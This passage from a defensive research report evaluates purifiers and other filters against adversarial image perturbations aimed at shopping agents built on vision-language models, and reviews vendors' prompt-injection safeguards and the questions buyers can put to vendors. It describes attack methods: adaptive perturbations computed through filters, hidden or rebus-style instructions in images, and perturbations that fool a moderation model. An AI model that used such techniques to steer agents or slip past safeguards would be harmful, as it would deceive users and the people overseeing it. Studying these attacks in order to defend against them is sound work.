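| SSNI | 2.8 | Vote of 10 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | −0.8 | Vote of 8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Shrinking lowers scores by far the most. The drop is 35.7 points on text and 16.5 on shop pages, even though the product photos are much larger than letters. On the held-out questions, the drop is 41.5 points, compared with 5.9 for the four-step purifier at full size.

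The four-step purifier also seems to do much less damage to text than the 200-step one, mostly because of the readout. "Average of 4" means scoring four draws separately and averaging the scores, which estimates how well the agent does with a single draw. Scored that way, the agent loses 10.8 points with the four-step purifier and 11.4 with the 200-step one. The four-step purifier's loss falls to 4.0 only with a vote over 20 draws.

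Voting helps because different draws damage different details. If each draw of a price tag has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others, more than half of 20 draws will give the right answer about 95% of the time.

On shop pages, Lin and colleagues average the model's scores for the five product numbers over four draws and choose the product with the highest average. This uses more information than a vote, because a draw in which two products score almost equally has less effect on the choice between them. But the operator needs access to the scores, which may not be available for a rented model. Without them, the operator can still take a vote over the chosen products, which works with any model.

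Each draw requires another run of the VLM as well as the purifier. An operator who can run only one draw should expect something closer to the 11-point loss on text than the 4-point one, and should measure the loss on shop pages again with one draw.

Results on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show that these figures may not hold for other models. Shrinking the images lowered its score on text by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the four-step purifier did at full size. The full-size purifier must therefore have lowered the score by about 26 points, several times the drop on Qwen3-VL. The drops from SSNI and DiffCAP remained small, at 2.1 and 0.1 points.

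How much DiffCAP lowers scores on text also differs between studies. Fu and colleagues measured a drop of 8.8 points on LLaVA-1.5, while Lin and colleagues found none on either Qwen model. The newer models, the full-size tiles and the eight votes probably all contribute to the difference.

### Protection for about three points of clean accuracy

The next table compares several purifiers with three transformations, which Lin and colleagues matched to reduce performance on clean images as much as the four-step purifier does. The unaware attacks used 60 development pages and 273 held-out pages. The adaptive attacks used 60 pages, except those on SSNI and DiffCAP, which used 20.

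| Filter | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy, unaware attacker | Same, held-out pages | Robust accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 44.0% | 8.3% |
| Color reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7% | 39.2% | Not tested |
| Noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.7% | Not tested |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3% | 85.0% | Not tested |
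| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 83.2% | 57.5% |
| Four steps, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 39.2% | 10.0% |

Against attackers who don't know about the filter, the agent is right on more than twice as many pages with the four-step purifier as with JPEG, and both filters reduce accuracy on clean images by the same amount. The gap is much larger than the sampling error and also appears on the held-out pages. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy against the hardened perturbations was 78.3% with the purifier and 28.3% with the best transformation that lost the same accuracy on clean images.

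The result of the comparison doesn't depend on how Lin and colleagues matched the filters' losses on clean images. The strongest JPEG setting they tried, quality 10, kept 68.3% of choices correct under attack but lost 7.5 points on clean images, so it protected less and did more harm than the four-step purifier. Milder compression didn't help either. Quality 95 lost only 1.0 point on clean images, but it kept just 28.3% of choices correct under attack, about the same as no filter. Quality 90 lost 3.5 points on clean images and quality 75 lost 4.0, and both protected less well than quality 60.

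These results also explain why JPEG looked so good in Seip and Hein's webshop. When Lin and colleagues ran that attack on their own pages, with its budget of 8/255, Seip and Hein's JPEG and blur settings kept 95% to 97% of the agent's choices correct. The same settings kept only 28% to 32% correct against the hardened perturbations. On TextVQA at 8/255, the robust accuracy of JPEG at quality 20 fell from 66.9% to 57.1% when the attacker added that setting to the compressions it anticipated. The four-step purifier kept 87.6% in the harder version of that test.

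A shop that processes sellers' photos already weakens these attacks. Lin and colleagues shrank each attacked photo to half its width and height, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again. The smooth perturbations then steered the unfiltered agent on 2 of 60 pages, down from 41, while the hardened ones still worked on 31. So an attacker can't rely on smoothness alone and has to design the perturbation to survive the shop's image processing. After this processing, accuracy was 90.8% with the purifier and 68.3% with the best matched transformation, a smaller but still substantial gap.

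### Why DiffCAP does badly here

DiffCAP restored most of LLaVA-1.5's performance in Fu and colleagues' tests, but on the shop pages it scored 30.0%, hardly better than no filter. An implementation error is unlikely to explain the difference. Lin and colleagues' version came within a point of the published accuracy on attacked images in two classification tests, and five variants of the stopping rule, including one that used the VLM's own encoder, all scored between 28% and 35% on these pages.

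The amount of noise explains most of the difference. DiffCAP's minimum depth of 0.04 adds noise of about 18 pixel steps, more than twice a budget of 8/255 but much less than 64/255. When Lin and colleagues used fixed depths instead, they kept 33.3% of choices correct at a depth of 0.048, about the same as with DiffCAP, and 75.0% at 0.175.

SSNI estimates the required noise depth from each image so that attacked images get more noise, but smooth perturbations are easy to mistake for ordinary content. Its estimated depth for the photo averaged 0.078 on clean pages and rose by less than 0.001 when the photo was attacked. DiffCAP's rule probably fails for a similar reason, since an image's embedding can stop changing while the perturbation is still there.

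A fixed depth of 0.175 loses exactly as much clean accuracy as SSNI and protects 18 points better, so an operator gains nothing by estimating the depth. SSNI does protect better than a fixed depth equal to its average over the attacked pages (56.7% against 33.3%), perhaps because it adds more noise to photos than to blank areas.

The attacks and tasks also differ. Fu and colleagues mostly tested untargeted attacks on captions, with budgets up to 16/255. Lin and colleagues' test on text questions at 8/255 is closer to those conditions. In that test, accuracy was 60.6% with DiffCAP and 22.8% without a filter.

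Both sets of results can therefore be right. DiffCAP is a reasonable choice against small perturbations where text matters, but a poor one for product photos in which a seller can make large changes.

### When the seller knows the filter

For the adaptive attacks, Lin and colleagues computed exact gradients through the purifiers and approximated them with BPDA for JPEG. They ran the search for 60 steps on the same page the agent would see, which gave the attacker more information than a real seller would have. Robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG and from 87.5% to 57.5% with the four-step purifier.

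The version with more noise, which raises the depth outside the region of strongest attention from 0.2 to 0.3, kept 80.8%. It loses 2.3 more points on clean images. In return, it gains almost nothing against an attacker unaware of the filter, but 23 points against an adaptive one. The best setting therefore depends on which attacker the operator expects.

All these figures are upper limits, because a better search could lower them. When Lin and colleagues extended the search to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with a fixed depth of 0.2 and from 97.5% to 95% with the four-step purifier. These starting figures are higher than those in the table, where each page counts the worst of three perturbations.

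A second check is harder to interpret. On 10 pages, the four-step purifier kept 70% accuracy at 8/255 and 75% at 24/255, although a larger attack budget should never help the defender. One page could account for the difference. Accuracy fell to 30% at 128/255, as it should if the attack works, but such small samples can't show how close the search came to the strongest possible attack.

### The decision, the attack and the cost fall on the same pixels

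Lin and colleagues tried in several ways to protect clean accuracy by purifying only the parts of the page that matter least. This fails because the agent, the attacker and the purifier all depend on the same small part of the page.

- *The decision.* Hiding the photo of the requested product reduced the agent to guessing, while hiding one of the other photos left it right 93.5% of the time.
- *The attack.* On TextVQA, perturbing only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images. Perturbing an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images.
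- *The cost.* Purifying only the product photos cost as much clean accuracy as purifying the whole page. Purifying everything except the photos cost 0.8 points, which is within the error. The same held for the text regions in TextVQA.

So purifying less of the page saves computing time but doesn't reduce the loss of accuracy. The time saved could be considerable, because covering a page of 960 by 540 pixels takes 15 overlapping tiles, while the five photos take only one tile each. But the software has to find every photo, since an attacker could use any it missed.

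The four-step purifier also left a median of 91% of a smooth perturbation's energy in the photo, and purifying at a fixed depth of 0.4 still left 62%. The agent nevertheless chose correctly on most pages, so an operator can't judge a purifier by how much of the perturbation it removes.

### What the shop pages leave out

The task is easier than real shopping. The agent has to find the photo that shows the named kind of object, whereas a customer often chooses between several similar jackets. A purifier could change a jacket's collar or buttons without lowering the agent's score in this test. The agent also never has to compare prices, which helps explain why purifying the rest of the page did so little harm.

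The product photos come from ImageNet, and the diffusion model that cleans them was also trained on ImageNet. So it probably works better on them than it would on studio photos with a white background and a printed discount.

The agent makes one decision per page, so the study doesn't measure how errors build up over a long task. Both VLMs are small open models from the same family, and the study includes no transfer attacks.

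### The time budget

Lin and colleagues measured their times on H100 processors, which are designed for data centers. If the four draws of the readout run one after another, the four-step purifier adds 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 seconds per page, or 126 seconds (about two minutes) over a 30-page task.

| Purifier | Draws per page | Added time per page | Added time over 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 4 | 4.2 s | 2.1 min |
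| 200 steps | 4 | 182 s | 91 min |
| SSNI | 10 | 124 s | 62 min |
| DiffCAP | 8 | 4.6 s | 2.3 min |

The 200-step version is too slow for a customer who is waiting, and it protects no better than the four-step version. A two-minute delay may be acceptable for an agent that shops in the background.

The draws are independent, so four processors could finish them in about a second per page with the same total computation. If purification time is proportional to the number of tiles, cleaning only the photos would cut the sequential time to about 1.4 seconds per page, or 42 seconds over the task. None of these figures include the extra runs of the VLM.

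Text-heavy images take longer. One four-step draw on a TextVQA photograph takes 1.41 seconds, so using 20 votes, the setting that lost 4 points of accuracy on clean images, adds 28 seconds to a single question. JPEG compression adds about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor.

### Choosing a setting from one's own images

The following procedure adapts Lin and colleagues' method for an operator who has to choose a filter for a particular product.

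1. *Collect ordinary images from the product itself.* Include pages on which the right answer depends on a price, a size or a small detail of the photo, and record the right answers. Set half of them aside as a held-out set.
2. *Run the unfiltered agent twice on the same images.* The difference between the two runs shows how much accuracy varies by chance.
3. *Fix the readout.* Decide how many seconds and how many runs of the VLM the product can afford per page, and use that number of draws from here on.
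4. *Measure the clean cost of a range of settings.* Try fixed diffusion depths such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on full-size tiles, along with several JPEG qualities. Compare each filter with the unfiltered agent on the same images, and report text and photos separately.
5. *Set a limit on the clean cost and drop every setting that exceeds it.*
6. *Attack the remaining settings.* Use perturbations hardened against the product's own image processing, then adaptive attacks that follow the testing checklist in the previous section.
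7. *Pick the mildest setting after which robust accuracy stops rising clearly.* Run it once on the held-out set. If the clean cost there is much higher, collect more images and start again.

Step 4 needs more images than most people would expect. With 200 pages, the four-step purifier's estimated loss on clean pages is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take roughly 2,300 pages.

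For the limit in step 5, it helps to estimate how common attacks would have to be for the filter to pay off. If *c* is the clean cost and *g* the accuracy gained on attacked pages, the filter increases the total number of correct choices when the share of attacked pages exceeds

*c* / (*c* + *g*).

For the four-step purifier, *c* is 3.0 and *g* is about 59 points, so attacks would have to appear on about 5% of pages. JPEG at quality 60 has the same *c* but a *g* of only about 12 points, so attacks would have to appear on 20% of pages. These thresholds apply if all wrong choices are equally bad. If a wrong choice caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, *g* is multiplied by ten and the purifier's threshold falls to about 0.5%.

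Lin and colleagues' results for fixed depths show how step 7 works in practice.

| Fixed depth | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy, unaware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

If the operator can accept a loss of up to 5 points on ordinary images, a depth of 0.2 is the best choice. A depth of 0.3 loses 3 more points, and its gain under attack is within the error. At 0.4 the agent does no better under attack because the purifier damages the product images. If the limit is 2 points, a depth of 0.1 protects far better than any transformation within that limit, none of which kept more than 29% of choices correct. If the operator expects adaptive attackers and can accept a loss of just over 5 points, the four-step purifier with more noise is the better choice.

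The operator should repeat at least steps 2 to 5 after any change to the model, the image size or the number of draws. The same four-step purifier lowered scores on text by 4 points with one Qwen model and by about 26 with another.

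## What deployed products are known to use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a lot about how their products handle harmful pictures and hidden instructions, but very little about adversarial perturbations. It isn't publicly known whether any of them runs a purifier or a perturbation detector. The closest any of them comes to saying so is an Anthropic security post that mentions "manipulated images", but the phrase probably refers to something else.

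A safeguard is *documented* if the vendor describes it, *inferred* if outsiders deduce it from how the product behaves, and otherwise *unknown*. Vendors have good reasons to keep some security measures private, so a product may have a filter even if its vendor doesn't mention one.

### Four safeguards that all count as image scanning

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on the perturbed jacket photo |
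|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Looks for pictures or requests that break a content policy | None, because a jacket breaks no policy |
| Injection classifier | Looks for commands aimed at the model, such as "forward these emails" | Probably none, because the photo contains no command |
| Purifier | Rebuilds the pixels | May remove the attack's effect |
| Perturbation detector | Looks for signs that someone computed a change to the pixels | May flag the photo |

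A vendor that has only the first of these can truthfully tell a customer that it scans every image.

### Moderation of harmful pictures

Moderation is the best documented of the four. OpenAI uses a multimodal model to monitor ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator. The model checks both the pictures users supply and the ones the generator produces, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and the intent of a request.

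The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also concern harmful content. They combine text and images into requests that the model should refuse, and measure how often its response is safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't measure whether a perturbed image would make the model misidentify an object, such as mistaking a $50 watch for a Rolex.

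Companies that build their own assistants can rent or download moderation tools. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can check images for categories such as violence and sexual content, and Amazon said in 2025 that it blocks up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. That is a best case, and the figure is hard to use without knowing what share of harmless images the same setting blocks. Meta's Llama Guard models, which anyone can download, sort text and images into categories of harm.

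A moderation model that reads pictures is a VLM, so an attacker can perturb a harmful picture to get it past the moderator. Meta's researchers tested this attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024. Adversarial perturbations made the model classify harmful requests as safe, though it was harder to fool when it also judged the assistant's answer. Vendors rarely publish perturbation tests of their own safeguards. This one measured whether perturbations can fool the moderator, and Llama Guard doesn't check harmless pictures for perturbations.

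### Classifiers for injected instructions

In a post that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says its browser safeguards scan all untrusted content before the model reads it, using classifiers that detect "adversarial commands embedded in various forms—hidden text, manipulated images, deceptive UI elements". When a classifier finds an attack, the system adjusts Claude's behavior.

Anthropic documents that it scans images for commands. That clearly covers a picture with instructions in faint lettering, but not the webshop seller's photo, which only makes one jacket more attractive to the agent. Perturbations that act like an instruction, for example by making a model add spam to its answers, fall in between, and it is unclear from the post whether the classifiers would catch them.

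The same post gives attack success rates for the Chrome extension with and without these safeguards.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards hardly helped against this attacker, while the improved ones stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that worked on the bare model. The attacker, which Anthropic calls adaptive, gets 100 attempts in each environment. It tries and combines known injection techniques, which is much weaker than computing a perturbation through the filter and the model together. The post gives no false positive rate and doesn't break the results down by type of attack, so the classifiers could do badly on images and still produce these averages.

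Later Claude models do better on injected instructions. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has separate injection tests for coding, computer use and browser use, but none of its section headings mentions perturbed images.

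Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card also covers prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It is unknown whether Anthropic tested computed perturbations on either model. Anthropic still warns on the browser agent's help page that use "carries inherent risks" despite the classifiers.

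OpenAI puts more emphasis on training. It built an attacking model, GPT-Red, to generate injected instructions, and trained GPT-5.6 on them. It continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test, which used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, and gave the attacker 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

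Opus 5's rate on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts was 2.0%, but the two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so the models can't be ranked by these figures.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its current model, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the card's headline safety points, which include weaker resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI says it responded by adjusting when the models refuse. None of the listed points concerns perturbed images, so OpenAI's practice on perturbations counts as unknown for GPT-6.2 Astra too.

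Google set out five safeguards for Gemini in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025):

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in formats such as emails and files
- reminders to the model to stick to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links and of external images from answers
- user confirmation for risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event
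- notices that tell users when Google has stopped an attack

Gemini removes external images from its answers, where an attacker could use them to smuggle data out. This measure does not check incoming images. The post's figure of more than 99.9% is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks. Google gives no error rate for the injection classifiers.

The post dates from June 2025, when Gemini 2.5 was current, and Google said it would add more defenses. It is unclear how much of the post still applies to Gemini 4. Two months after the post, Trail of Bits got Gemini's web interface to follow text that appeared only when the software shrank an image, so any checks running at the time did not stop the attack.

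According to their 2025 documentation, two cloud products that screen for injected instructions, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor, mainly checked text. Prompt Shields examined the user's prompt and any accompanying documents, and Model Armor examined prompts, responses and the text of files. Either may have added image checks since. A text check could catch instructions written in an image if the customer first extracted the words, but this would not help with an adversarially perturbed image that contains no words, such as a photo of a jacket.

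Extracting text doesn't always catch the instructions in an image. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles used by the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A cat next to a document stood for the Unix command "cat", which displays a file, and a trash can next to a document stood for deleting one. Models converted the puzzles into commands. Text recognition finds nothing to flag in such an image, and a purifier wouldn't help either, because a good one preserves the objects that convey the instruction.

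### Purifiers and perturbation detectors

Product behavior suggests only one thing about pixel-level purification and perturbation detection, which is that vendors are unlikely to run a strong purifier on every image. Current models accept screenshots at or near full size and read small print in them, and heavy purification would destroy that detail. Vendors could still use a light purifier, purify only flagged images, or run a detector that changes no pixels.

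| Product | Documented | Inferred from behavior | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | For GPT-6 Astra, training against injected instructions and tests with harmful text-and-image requests | Strong purification of every image is unlikely | Any filter or test for perturbations |
| Claude in Chrome | Classifiers for commands, including in "manipulated images" | Strong purification of every image is unlikely | Whether "manipulated" includes computed perturbations; the false positive rate |
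| Gemini | Classifiers for instructions in emails and files; user confirmation | In August 2025, hidden text in shrunken images got through | Whether the classifiers examine pictures; what changed for Gemini 4 |
| Prompt Shields and Model Armor | Checks on text (2025) | Nothing | Current image checks |
| Bedrock Guardrails and Llama Guard | Moderation of harmful pictures | Nothing | Any search for perturbations in harmless pictures |

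A product's behavior is weak evidence of which defenses it uses, even when an attack works. The browser company Brave hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background and took a screenshot with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which then acted on them. In Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the researchers suggest that Comet extracts the text with character recognition, but add that they can't be sure because its code isn't public. They could tell that no safeguard had stopped the attack, but not which safeguards Comet has.

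### Why transfer attacks can't reveal a filter

Transfer attacks can't establish whether a commercial assistant filters images. Perturbations computed on open models could fool an assistant that has a filter, or fail against one that doesn't.

Published attack success rates on commercial models vary widely. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 100% of images with GPT-5, 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% with Claude 4.0. A Claude model also had the lowest rate in Zhang and colleagues' fake-news test. Seip and Hein's product photos had little effect on either commercial model they tested.

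The lower figures for Claude don't show that Anthropic filters images, because a difference in vision encoders could produce the same figures. For example, an attack could succeed on 40% of images with each of two assistants for different reasons. The first has no filter, but its encoder differs from the ones the attacker used, so only 40% of the perturbations carry over. The second has an encoder similar to the attacker's, so 80% carry over, but a filter stops half of them.

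Attacks can also fail without any filter, as Seip and Hein's comparison attack did on open models. A low attack success rate may reflect ordinary resizing, a stricter definition of success, or a model that declines to answer. For example, a model that refuses to name people in photographs can't give the name the attacker wanted.

A successful attack doesn't show that a product has no filter either, because filters let many perturbations through, as JPEG compression did with M-Attack-v2. A 100% success rate does show that any filter in place failed to stop that attack.

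Isolating a filter's effect requires running the same images through the same model with the filter on and off, which usually only the vendor can do.

### What official guidance recommends

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them, lists both kinds of filter. Its "input restoration" entry recommends processing all inputs to cancel or reverse possible perturbations. Its "adversarial input detection" entry recommends detecting adversarial inputs before they reach the model and blocking them.

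In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, the US standards agency NIST names only three kinds of defense that have proved resilient against perturbations: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that small changes can't alter a network's output. Its list doesn't include compression, purification or detection. NIST notes that the three it names all reduce accuracy or require more computation.

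ATLAS lists defenses that can be tried, while NIST identifies those that have held up under determined attack. Researchers have often broken filters that looked strong in their designers' tests, so a buyer should give NIST's list more weight when a vendor promises robustness. Citing ATLAS shows that a vendor's filter belongs to a recognized category but doesn't show how well it works.

NIST advises developers to assume that injected instructions will sometimes succeed wherever a model reads untrusted content, and to design the surrounding system accordingly. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, the security nonprofit OWASP similarly recommends minimal access rights and human approval for high-risk actions. It also says that defenses specific to multimodal attacks need more research.

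### Why vendors may prefer other defenses

Vendors give some of their reasons for the defenses they use. NVIDIA argues that input filtering alone can't keep up with attacks that combine text and images, and recommends checking the model's outputs and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Google intends its layered defenses to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers toward methods that are easier to detect. Anthropic cites the many places where a web page can hide an instruction and the many actions a browser agent can take.

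A vendor can also measure how well limits on actions work. During the pilot of Claude's browser agent, users could restrict it to certain websites and had to confirm purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from categories of sites such as financial services. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that such steps cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%.

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask the user. In simulated workplaces, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve. These tests were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so they didn't measure how well confirmation works when an attacker has misled the model.

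The research on filters suggests other reasons products may not use them, though these are inferences. Purification takes time and degrades small text, detectors would raise huge numbers of false alarms in a product with a billion users, and attackers can test their images against any public defense. A perturbation filter also addresses only perturbed images, whereas a rule that the agent may not pay without approval applies whether the attack came through an email, a web page or a photo.

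Benchmarks may also matter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, ran a large public competition in injecting instructions into agents. They defined the attack as adversarial instructions embedded in outside content, and OpenAI used a copy of the competition to test GPT-Red. Computed perturbations have no comparable shared test, so a vendor that improved its defenses against them would have no standard score to publish.

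These are good reasons for a vendor not to rely on a perturbation filter, but the alternatives don't stop every attack. Limiting a model's tools doesn't prevent harm from the answer itself, and a model trained to ignore commands is still vulnerable to attacks that contain none. Confirmation protects the jacket buyer only if the buyer looks at the product before approving it, and even then, a buyer who asked for "a good jacket" may see nothing wrong with the attacker's.

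### Questions for a vendor

1. *Which images do you scan?* Ask separately about uploads, pictures in documents, images fetched from a web address, and screenshots. Ask too whether the scan happens before or after the last resizing step.
2. *What do you scan them for?* Get separate answers for harmful content, readable instructions and computed perturbations. If the vendor uses a phrase like "manipulated images", ask for three examples that the scanner would catch and one that it would miss.
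3. *Do you change the pixels, beyond resizing and format conversion?* If so, ask for the accuracy lost on small text.
4. *Have you tested perturbations that contain no text or command?* A useful answer gives the perturbation budget, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knew about the model and the filter. "We red-team continuously" is not an answer to this question.
5. *What are the detection rate and the false positive rate at the setting you actually use?* Both should come from images like the buyer's own. A detector tuned on holiday photos may behave quite differently on invoices.
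6. *How many attempts did the attacker get?* If a model resists 99.79% of independent attempts, an attacker with 15 tries still succeeds about 3% of the time. VentureBeat compared three developers when GPT-5.2 was recent, and only one published success rates for repeated attempts, or with safeguards both on and off. OpenAI has since begun to publish rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.
7. *Do those results apply to the product we are buying?* Anthropic's published rates are for its Chrome extension and the classifiers it pairs with it. A company that calls the same model through a programming interface should not assume that it gets the same classifiers.
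8. *What happens when the scanner flags an image?* The product might block it, warn the model, withhold tools or do nothing visible. Ask whether the customer receives the flag and can log it.
9. *Will you run our test images with the safeguard on and off?* Supply clean photos, perturbed copies, and copies with random noise of the same size. The noisy copies show whether the model is failing because of the attack or simply because the picture is worse.
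10. *Will you tell us when any of this changes?* A new model, size limit or classifier can make the earlier answers obsolete.

A vendor may reasonably decline to reveal how a detector works, but it can still share error rates under a confidentiality agreement. If it won't answer questions 2 and 4 even then, the buyer should plan as if the product had no defense against perturbations.
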